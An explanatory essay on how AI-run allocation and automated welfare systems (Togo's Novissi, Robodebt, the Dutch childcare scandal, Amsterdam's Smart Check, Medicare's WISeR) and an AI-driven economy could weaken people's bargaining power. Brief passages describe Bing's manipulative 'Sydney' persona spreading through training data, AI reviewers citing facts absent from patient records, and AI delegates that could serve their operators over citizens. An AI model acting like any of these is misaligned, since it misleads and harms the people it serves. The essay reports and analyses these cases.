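A form with only numbers and tick-boxes would remove most of the writing bias. The Democratic AI rule used only the players' starting coins and payments, and it treated every player alike. But an allocator that can't tell people from AIs may still favour AIs because of its goal. In the common-pool game, suppose two of the four players were AI agents that returned 72% of whatever they received, while the people returned 60%. Each unit given to an AI agent would put 1.008 units back into the pool, and each unit given to a person only 0.84. An allocator that maximised the total kept by all players over a long game would have an incentive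 to send most of the pool to the AI agents, because what they kept would count towards that total.

The outcome could be very different if the goal counted only what the people kept. If the AI agents were willing to return everything, the allocator could give them 143 of the 200 units, get back 200, and give the other 57 to the people, who could keep it all. Four people could keep the same total between them by returning 71% every round. This is a tiny model of an AI-run economy that supplies people who do no work, and it depends on the AI agents being willing to keep nothing and on someone choosing the right goal.

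### What the games take for granted

In the Democratic AI game, the money came from the players, and the AI had to treat the rich player well because the others needed that player's coins. Otherwise, an AI that aimed only to win votes might have taken as much as it could from the rich player, since the poorer players held three of the four votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training on votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and they suggest adding protections to the AI's goal, as constitutions do for minorities. If machines produced nearly everything, most people would have nothing to withhold and would have to rely on their votes alone for protection.

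The learned rule doesn't define what players who start with no coins should get, because it pays according to the fraction of their coins that players put in, and for them that fraction is zero divided by zero. The rule is also harsh towards anyone who puts in less than half. That makes sense when low payments are a choice, but it would be cruel to people who had lost their income to automation. The rich player in the game also couldn't take the 10 coins to a group with a friendlier rule, as an investor can.

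The researchers also had to choose the AI's goal, which was to win votes, to maximize equality multiplied by productivity, or to maximize the total that players kept. Each goal produced a different kind of rule. All three goals were reasonable, and the researchers had nothing to gain from the split. A company that ran the allocator could set a goal that includes increasing its own share of the money.

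The players' votes took effect because the game's software carried out the result. Koster and colleagues don't want AI systems to make policy without human intervention, and see their method as a way to draft rules that elected representatives could adopt or reject. Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes leaves out much of democracy, including deliberation and representative leadership. They also warn that people who know their choices will train an allocator may try to steer it. For example, rich players could refuse to pay into the fund during the pilot games so that the AI learns it has to offer them more.

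## Automated decisions about welfare payments

Governments already use software to help decide who receives public money, and some of those decisions have put families in debt for years. In the laboratory games, by contrast, the stakes were small and players could vote on the rule that divided their money.

Some of this software only applies a simple rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, did arithmetic that a clerk could have done with a calculator. Other systems use machine learning to learn from past examples which details tend to go with poverty or fraud. These include Togo's emergency cash programme, the Dutch tax office's screening of childcare benefits and Amsterdam's check on welfare applications. A pilot in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses commercial AI tools whose workings are secret.

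### Togo's emergency cash

In April 2020, during the first Covid lockdowns, Togo's government launched Novissi, which sent people about $10 every two weeks by mobile phone. It first paid informal workers around the capital, using the occupations they had given when they registered to vote. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped it choose them:

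1. They took estimates of wealth for every 2.4 km square of the country, which other researchers had made by applying machine learning to satellite images. From these they ranked Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, and the government picked the poorest 100.
2. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people in those areas and asked about their homes and belongings. A formula turned the answers of 8,915 people into an estimate of how poor each one was.
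3. The researchers matched the answers to each person's phone records and trained a model to predict poverty from the way people used their phones.
4. The model then gave a score to other subscribers of Togo's two phone companies.
5. People applied by dialling a code and entering their voter number. The programme paid those who had registered to vote in one of the 100 cantons and whose score fell below a cut-off. There was enough money for 29% of the people there.

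An exclusion error is a failure to pay someone who should have been paid. Suppose a programme can pay 290 of the 1,000 people in a district and is meant to pay the poorest 290. If only 136 of the poorest 290 get money, the other 154 are exclusion errors, a rate of 53%. The remaining 154 payments go to people who are less poor, and these are inclusion errors.

That 53% is the phone model's actual rate in the rural programme. The researchers compared it with other ways to choose the same number of people, and then simulated a nationwide programme using an earlier household survey:

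| Method | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Paying the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Paying the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Full household register, best formula | no data | 37% |
| Picking people at random | 70% | 71% |

The model reached 47 of every 100 poor people in the rural programme, compared with 39 if recipients had been chosen by prefecture. A full register would have done much better than either. Simpler registers, such as a list of what each household owns, would have missed 40% to 46% of poor people nationwide. The 37% is also a best case, because the formula was new and such formulas become less accurate as they age. But Togo had no register and no time to make one.

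The rural comparison probably makes the phone model look slightly better than it is. The interviewers couldn't measure what people consumed, so the researchers counted people as poor if the formula placed them in the bottom 29%. The formula explains only about half of the differences in consumption, and the researchers had trained the phone model to match it. In the nationwide simulation, which used measured consumption, the model's lead over the canton method was only two points. Aiken and colleagues instead attribute the smaller lead to where people live being a better guide to their wealth across a whole country than within its poorest districts. A rule that paid only farm workers would have missed 48% of poor people nationwide, slightly fewer than the model.

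The model also needs frequent retraining. When the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, the share of payments that reached poor people fell by 10% to 14%, which eliminated most of the gain over choosing recipients by district.

The model never assessed most of the poor people who received nothing. About 40% of eligible voters tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If poor people registered at the same rate and the model then identified 47% of those who registered, the programme paid about 14 of every 100 poor voters. This estimate is rough because the causes of exclusion overlap, and it doesn't account for the 27% of registrations that came from phone numbers with no record to score. The model didn't wrongly reject women more often than men, but in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

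Paying everyone would avoid errors in choosing recipients, but Novissi's rural budget was about $4 million for 154,238 registered people, which is $26 each, or $89 each if only the poorest 29% are paid. Aiken and colleagues calculate that even a rather inaccurate choice of recipients does more good than the tiny universal payment, as long as the number of recipients is well chosen. The case for choosing weakens as the budget grows, so an AI-run economy rich enough to pay everyone a living income would have less reason to accept a system that misses half the poor.

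There is little newer evidence. *Poverty Mapping*, a review from July 2026, covers the Togo programme and a test in Afghanistan. The Afghan test, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), checked whether phone records could have identified the families that an anti-poverty programme had already chosen. Given one family in the programme and one outside it, the model would rank the programme family as poorer 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a list of household belongings, 71% for measured consumption and 50% for random guessing, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026). The test covered only families with phones and did not affect any payments.

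### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover welfare payments that the Australian government had overpaid. The software took a person's income for a longer period from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose Mia is unemployed for the first half of the year, truthfully reports no income, and receives A$500 a fortnight. In the second half she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. The software divides her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, assigning her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If people who earn A$1,000 a fortnight get no benefit, she appears to owe 13 payments of A$500, or A$6,500, even though she owes nothing.

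The government then asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't send enough information owed the debt. The government collected it by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds, drawing on bank accounts and hiring private debt collectors. Some people couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government had markers on file to protect vulnerable people from the scheme, but these often lapsed.

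The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 (88%) of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. Terry Carney and other tribunal members rejected income averaging, Carney in 2017. The department neither followed these decisions nor appealed against them. The Canberra Times reported, from the findings of a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with strong powers), that an appeal would have taken the cases to a higher level of the tribunal, where they would have become public. People who won no longer owed their debts, but the software kept making the same error for everyone else.

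A class action over Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a few people sued on behalf of many, began in November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government promised to cancel the debts and refund A$751 million, and in 2021 it agreed to pay another A$112 million, including legal costs. The additional payment came to less than A$300 for each of the 394,000 people entitled to a share.

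The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers and officials had known they were breaking the law. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the victims' lawyers appealed. In June 2026 a second judge approved another A$475 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). He found that the scheme's illegality had "certainly" become clear by 2017, more than two years before the scheme stopped. About 125,000 people will share the money (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). Each will get around A$3,500 after the company that financed the case takes its A$35 million. Relatives who suffered psychiatric illness after a death connected with a Robodebt can also claim. The scheme has cost the government over A$2.4 billion, more than the total of the false debts it raised.

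### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office, which also pays childcare benefits, used machine learning to pick out parents who might be cheating. The model scored applications for risk and for a time treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications by hand, without being told what had raised the score.

A harsh rule then caused much of the harm. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their own share of a childcare bill, the tax office could demand the whole year's benefit back. A family that received €10,000 and had receipts for all but €300 of its own share could owe the full €10,000. A model that picked families at random would have been fairer to foreigners, but the families it picked would have faced the same rule.

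Parents could object and go to court, but winning was difficult because, until October 2019, the country's highest court for benefit cases accepted the tax office's reading of the law. Some parents never received a "stop letter", the notice that explained why their payments had ended, so they had no opportunity to prove that they weren't committing fraud. The Cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate victims and resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

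The number of victims is still in dispute. The government first expected several thousand, but 44,000 people have received compensation. NL Times (2026) reported that, according to a newspaper's sources, at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The government had counted people as victims if they had no stop letter, though officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received one. Each accepted parent gets at least €30,000, so the mistake would have cost at least €600 million. Poor record-keeping had left innocent parents unable to defend themselves, and it later prevented the government from identifying them.

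By early 2024 the government had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears (NL Times, *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit*, 2024). But the compensation office has paid €44 million in fines for missing deadlines, and the expected cost of the whole operation has reached €11.7 billion, NL Times reported. A committee warned in January 2025 that full recovery might take 15 to 20 years (NL Times, *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene*, 2025). The government still aims to pay everyone by the end of 2027, according to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal).

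### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model that flagged welfare applications for further investigation. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and was trained on the city's past cases. The city wrote in its public algorithm register that the model treated nearly all groups more equally than city staff did and was better at identifying which applications needed further investigation.

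The city had found bias in early tests and corrected it. When it tried the model on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported an investigation of the project. MIT Technology Review, which took part in that investigation, reported that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot. The city scrapped the system.

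Past cases are flawed training data for a system meant to detect fraud, because the records mainly cover applicants whom officials chose to investigate. If officials used to check single mothers more often, the records will show more mistakes by single mothers, even if other applicants made mistakes just as often. A correction based on old records may not hold for new applicants.

Fraud models can also flag mostly innocent people when few applications deserve an investigation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications do. A model catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, which is about 143 people. Of the 173 people it flags, 83% have done nothing wrong. A fair investigator can clear them, with some delay and embarrassment. Under the Robodebt procedure, most of those 143 people might have ended up paying.

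Amsterdam's experience is encouraging in one respect. The city decided beforehand to judge the model on live applications and keep it only if it worked better for residents, a test that Robodebt did not have.

### Medicare's AI reviewers

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to ask for approval before a procedure. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. For 13 services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal injections for back pain, doctors must either request approval in advance or have their bill reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies use AI to review the requests.

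Under rules set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a qualified clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and patients can appeal if Medicare refuses to pay, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The software can approve a request without a clinician's review. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), the head of Humata Health, the company that covers Oklahoma, said that 88% of the requests whose records support approval are approved immediately.

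However, the companies earn a percentage of the savings, so they make money when Medicare doesn't pay. Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the company's share is 10%. It earns nothing by approving the request and $100 by rejecting it. It loses the $100 if the patient wins an appeal, but many sick people may not appeal. CMS cuts the pay of companies that make inaccurate or late decisions, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records. Even a 10% cut would leave the company in this example with $90.

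Those records show that two companies rejected over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, rejected more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, though the limit is three days. According to the Office of Sen. Cantwell, hospitals in Washington state said approvals that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks.

Some mistakes seem to come from the software. A radiologist in Tulsa told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer still refused the operation, citing numbness. The head of Humata said he had not heard of any invented facts. Outsiders can't check, because the companies don't publish how their tools work.

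Within weeks of the launch, CMS was sending warnings to four of the six companies, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). CMS told Innovaccer, the Ohio company, that it could lose pay for missing deadlines. Innovaccer had told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Approving everything may have wasted some money, but the failure didn't deprive patients of treatment.

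The best evidence on the effects is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reported that use of the spinal injections fell 15.0% and use of the other listed services fell 19.5%. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The researchers in Togo could calculate an exclusion error because they had a survey that showed who was poor, but nobody has an equivalent measure for WISeR.

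Appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, give some reason to worry. Government inspectors found in 2018 that 75% of appealed refusals were reversed, and in 2026 they found that 95% were reversed for care after a hospital stay, according to the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). People probably appeal the refusals that look most wrong, so the reversal rate would be lower if every refusal were appealed.

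Congress could still stop the pilot. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against considering a repeal, but a House committee approved a bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding. The current spending law expires on 11 December, and opponents could put that funding ban into the next one. CMS plans to expand the pilot, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

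### Why some errors lasted for years

The kind of software explains little about how long the errors lasted. Robodebt's rule was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University warned about it in 2017, according to ANU Reporter. It still ran for more than four years. Amsterdam's model was much harder to understand, and the city dropped it after a pilot. A simple rule helps because a judge or journalist can show that it is wrong, but someone still needs the power to stop it.

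The burden of proof mattered more. Robodebt treated silence as an admission, so an error became a debt unless the recipient challenged it. If officials had needed a payslip or an employer's record before demanding money, most errors would have led to an unanswered letter and no debt. The government would have had more work and would have failed to recover some real overpayments. WISeR also puts the burden on the person seeking care, although the doctor usually does the paperwork. Novissi required people to register, and that step excluded more people than the model did.

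Human review works only if the reviewer has the time, the facts and the authority to disagree with the software. Dutch officials who checked a high-risk family without knowing the reason for its score had little basis for disagreeing with it. The Medicare companies' clinicians have the authority, and they could have the time, since spending twenty minutes on each of 20,000 rejections would take about 13 full-time clinicians three months. Critics told TechTarget that busy clinicians tend to accept what the AI recommends. CMS could test this by adding requests that deserve approval, with a false recommendation to reject them, and counting how many the clinicians approve.

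An official who can overrule the software in one case may still have no power over the next one. Carney could cancel a debt but not the scheme, and the department exploited that limit. The class action succeeded partly because it covered hundreds of thousands of people who had never complained. The case also needed lawyers willing to work without pay unless they won. An automatic rule could achieve some of the same results at lower cost. If a tribunal rejected a calculation and the department didn't appeal within, say, a month, the department would have to stop using it for everyone. A single mistaken tribunal decision could then halt a sound programme for a while, but the department could prevent that by appealing.

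Recipients also need money to live on while they appeal. Someone with a wage or savings can wait a year for a tribunal, but someone who depends on the payment may have to accept the decision or go hungry. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for his spinal injections to avoid the approval process. A family living entirely on public transfers has no similar option if software stops its payments. Many more families could be in that position in an AI-run economy.

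Governments could keep paying people until an independent person has heard their appeal. Suppose software marks 1,000 monthly payments of $1,250 to be stopped, 200 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. If appeals take three months, continuing to pay would cost $3 million for the 800 families who weren't entitled to the money and $750,000 for the 200 who were. The government could recover part of the $3 million later. By contrast, some people wronged by Robodebt were still waiting for compensation in 2026, more than ten years after the first demands went out.

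## Oil states and the loss of bargaining power

Australia and the Netherlands eventually compensated many of the families they had wronged. Both governments depend on their people for votes, taxes and staff, and an AI-run economy could remove much of that dependence. Some writers expect that governments and companies would then have little reason to look after people.

### The intelligence curse

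Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. A technology company that competes for programmers will offer them perks such as laundry service. A state that relies on taxes does better when its people are educated and free to start businesses.

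Suppose a government spends $130,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years. With a 25% tax on pay, the government collects an extra $200,000, which is $70,000 more than it spent. If AI cut the gain in her pay to $2,000 a year, the government would collect only $20,000.

Oil can have a similar effect. A rentier state is one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers need roads from the wells to the port, but they gain little from a better school because their revenue doesn't depend on what the pupils later earn. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weak, though. The country's $24 trillion in minerals are still in the ground, where they earn the government nothing, and years of war also help explain its poverty.

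Drago and Laine expect AI to resemble oil because it takes enormous capital to develop and a few companies and states will probably control it. Governments would then depend on taxes from those companies. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. On this view, a country that began to get a similar share of its revenue from AI companies would be showing an early symptom of the resource curse.

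AI could weaken people's bargaining power even more than oil does. Oil runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to drill for it and guard it. AI would not run out, and it could also do the work of soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine point to the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron armed whole armies, and power then spread and inequality fell. Robot soldiers could concentrate power again, since their owner would not need the goodwill of a large army.

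Pensions are hard to explain as an investment, because many pensioners will never pay much tax again. Governments support pensioners partly because they vote. This falls under Drago and Laine's second reason, so their forecast depends on whether votes would still have much influence if most people contributed little besides their votes.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

Political scientists have tested the claim that dictatorships with a lot of oil are less likely to become democracies. Comparing countries can be misleading, because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore tracked each country over time, with some records going back to 1800, and found no evidence that relying on natural resources made countries less democratic. They judged that resources had helped democracy or made no difference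 to it in 45 of 53 states that relied on them.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data as Haber and Menaldo and disagreed with them. Most of the 53 states had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress. Haber and Menaldo's test would miss this difference, just as checking only whether children grow would miss the effect of a drug that stunts growth.

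The long record also obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross found a fivefold gap when they counted only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers.

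Lall (2017) filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and also found a curse that began after the nationalisations. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general curse exists, but they find substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross (2015) calls the evidence for that narrower claim robust.

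If oil money keeps dictators in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries were becoming more democratic in those decades anyway, but the gain relative to the general trend among these countries still averaged 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years, and 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980.

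The details fit the idea that oil money had paid for low taxes, public spending and a loyal army. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and after ten years had fallen by about 10% of GDP. Protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive, while state violence didn't rise. Something else that happened at the same time in each country could explain these changes, but Andersen and colleagues consider that unlikely. The finding is less encouraging for an AI-run economy, because AI revenue may never peak.

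The curse appeared only after governments captured the oil profits. If AI companies kept most of their profits, the closest precedent might be the oil countries of the 1950s, whose governments had less money to buy loyalty. A public fund that owned half of every large AI company would be more like the nationalisations of the 1970s. It could pay citizens well and still give the government a large income that didn't depend on citizens' work.

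### Why some rulers share the money

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and the same autocrat ruled each country for decades. Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that show how differently the two rulers used the money:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resource income per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
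| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want to keep their power and as much of the oil money as possible, so they share the money when they fear a revolt. This accounts for generous welfare in most Gulf monarchies. It is encouraging that an autocrat can cut child deaths by 94%, but the benefits depend on the ruler fearing a revolt. In 2020, when the oil price collapsed, Saudi Arabia ended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees and tripled its sales tax to 15%. Saudis had no elected national parliament through which to object.

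Drago and Laine add that a ruler who once bought off the public can later return to repression. AI could make this easier by helping police find organisers before a protest starts, and armed drones could defeat an uprising. A ruler who no longer feared a revolt would have less reason to keep paying the public.

Norway shares its oil money without any threat of revolt. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised its finance ministry, warned that other countries might struggle to copy it. When Norwegians found oil, their country had been a stable democracy since 1905. Its officials were competent and mostly honest, its courts worked, and journalists monitored the government. According to Drago and Laine's summary, Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did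 not. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that oil had not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, which recently became a major producer.

The research on oil mostly explains why dictatorships last, and it gives little reason to expect an established democracy to collapse. That is good news for today's democracies, which will have elections and courts before they have large AI revenues. But Norway, an oil-rich democracy, still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, so its politicians need people to work. None of these studies shows how an established democracy would behave if machines supplied three-quarters of its revenue and most of its police.

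### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because all three need human labour and thought. People also steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect this control to weaken too once machines do the work.

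Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, so firms mostly make what people want. Suppose output grew a hundredfold while people's share of spending fell to 5%. People would buy about seven times as much as they do now, but firms would earn 95% of their money from other buyers and build power grids and transport networks mainly for them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

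Culture is harder to measure. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs could write, recommend and repeat such ideas without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

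The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator relies on police officers who might refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. People also write the laws and judge cases under them. If AIs wrote the laws and judged the cases, laws could become so complicated that citizens needed an AI to understand them, and politicians might rely on AI advice about existing law. Elections could continue while voters had less and less influence over what the government did.

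Decline in one of these areas could weaken the others in ordinary ways. Companies that replaced their workers would have more money to lobby against limits on automation, as tobacco companies once spent heavily to influence laws and public opinion. If voters asked the government to control AI propaganda, officials would gain power over what people could say about them. If the government replaced lost wages with public transfers, people would come to depend on a state that relied less on them.

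Kulveit and colleagues support these links with historical examples but do not estimate how strong they are. Small effects might never add up to much, and voters could reverse some of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A recession, a war or an angry electorate could slow that progress. But competition discourages slowing down, since a company or country that held back could fall behind rivals that didn't.

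### Poor or dependent

Kulveit and colleagues' worry about public transfers applies even to generous payments. Suppose Nadia earns $40,000 a year as a nurse, and Paul gets $60,000 a year from a government that taxes AI companies. If the hospital cut Nadia's pay by 20%, she and her colleagues could leave, and the hospital might have to close wards. The government could cut Paul's payment by 20% and lose only his goodwill. He would still get $48,000, which is more than Nadia earns, but he would have no work to withhold and probably no other income.

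The government would have power over Paul even if it never made the cut. If officials hinted that people who joined protests would wait longer for their money, he might stay at home. A poor person with a secure right to a small payment could be freer to criticise the government than Paul is.

Pensioners also depend on the state, but politicians find it hard to cut their benefits because pensioners vote in large numbers and have working children who vote. They can also sue, as victims of Robodebt did. Paul would be in a stronger position with those protections. They are only partial, though, since Alaskans had votes and courts too and still lost about half of their dividend in a single year.

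### Would votes still count?

Automation wouldn't take away anyone's right to vote. If most people lost their wages, they would share an interest in high payments, and in a democracy they could elect politicians who promised them. Voters who don't pay income tax already have the same vote as those who do. This reply is strong in a country where the losers obey election results and court rulings.

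Governments obey the law partly because the people who would have to carry out illegal orders might refuse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), expects AIs to fill 99% of jobs in the military, government and private companies within 20 years. If 1,000 soldiers received an illegal order and each had a 5% chance of refusing, about 50 would refuse. A thousand robots running the same model would probably all obey or all refuse, and whoever trained or instructed the model would decide which.

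Patel wrote after the US Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He accepts that the department could have stopped buying from Anthropic but objects to its threat to destroy the company's business. By refusing, Anthropic did what individual soldiers and officials used to do. A company may be a good check on the government, but citizens don't elect its managers, and a government can pressure one company much more easily than a million soldiers.

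### Would wider ownership help?

If most families owned AI systems or shares in them, the government would have to tax those families for revenue. Drago and Laine want each person eventually to have an AI agent that acts on that person's judgement and knowledge and earns them money. The government would tax the person's income, as it does now.

This could restore some bargaining power, but much depends on what people own. A worker carries her skills in her head and can refuse to use them, whereas a shareholder can't switch off a data centre, and the government could seize her shares by changing a register. Someone who ran a useful AI on a computer at home would be harder to replace or expropriate, so Drago and Laine also propose cheap local computing. They acknowledge that local computing is expensive compared with data centres, which lower their costs by combining many users' requests. People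 who ran AI at home might earn less but have more control.

Drago has a commercial interest in this kind of remedy. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which takes a privacy-preserving approach to AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). The argument doesn't rely on his company, but it assumes that people keep their assets. A family that sold its shares or its computer during a bad year would be back in Paul's position.

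### Would slow change protect people?

Organisations may be slow to adopt AI even when it is capable. Drago and Laine list several possible obstacles, including regulation, sceptical managers and investors, high costs, union pressure and a lack of competitors who have already automated. They also expect AIs to take longer to master vague tasks that depend on context and whose results are hard to judge. A hospital might therefore have software that could plan its rotas and budgets years before its managers use it for that. Such delays would let people keep their jobs and bargaining power for longer.

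Slow change gives voters time to write rules while politicians still need them as workers, which would put them in Norway's position. Drago and Laine want this period to last as long as possible. They contrast it with Russia in the 1990s, where rapid reform let a few businessmen take over much of the economy before other institutions could adapt. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because people may not notice a gradual loss of influence, especially while they are getting richer. Both views could be right about different countries, since delay helps only if people use the time to write rules.

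### Which remedies restore leverage

Higher taxes on AI revenue would provide the income people would need, and the companies could afford them. But if officials set the payments each year, people would depend on those officials more. Drago and Laine suggest a wealth fund that must pay citizens a fixed percentage, and a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. Changing such a clause in the US Constitution would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A minority of voters could then block a cut, as long as courts enforced the clause and officials obeyed. Legislators could still shrink the fund by lowering the taxes that fed it, so the clause would have to protect those taxes too.

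Technology that helps people work, instead of replacing them, would raise their income and bargaining power. A nurse who could treat twice as many patients with an AI's help would be harder to do without. Drago and Laine admit that this can't last forever, because AI may eventually do better without the nurse. They still value the delay because it gives people time to acquire assets and pass laws.

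A rule that people rather than AI must command police units, judge serious cases and approve the use of force would provide no income for most families. It might still protect their payments more than a larger fund would, because a government that wanted to ignore a court would need many people's cooperation. It would also make government slower and more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits on AI to be temporary, because officials and companies would gain by evading them and rival countries might not adopt them. An arms agreement could make rival countries more likely to adopt the limits, but it would not reduce the incentive for officials and companies to evade them.

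Drago and Laine would also ban AIs from owning assets or sitting on company boards, and Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership among their options. Such rules would stop AIs from accumulating property in their own names but would not help people who own none. The rules could even strengthen a small group of human owners by reducing competition for control.

Better ways of consulting voters could help people use the power they have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent individual citizens, and Drago and Laine want AIs to track which companies lobbied for which laws. A delegate might have spotted that thousands of people had received the same false Robodebt demand and helped them sue together years earlier. But a delegate's complaint would matter only if a court or legislature had to answer it, and a delegate run by the government or an AI company could serve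 its operator rather than the citizen.

People who live on public transfers would be safer with several sources of support, such as a national payment, a small holding of capital and a local co-operative that grows food. They could then lose one and still have enough to live on if they protested. Several sources would cost more to run than a single payment, and a government that controlled the police could still threaten them all.
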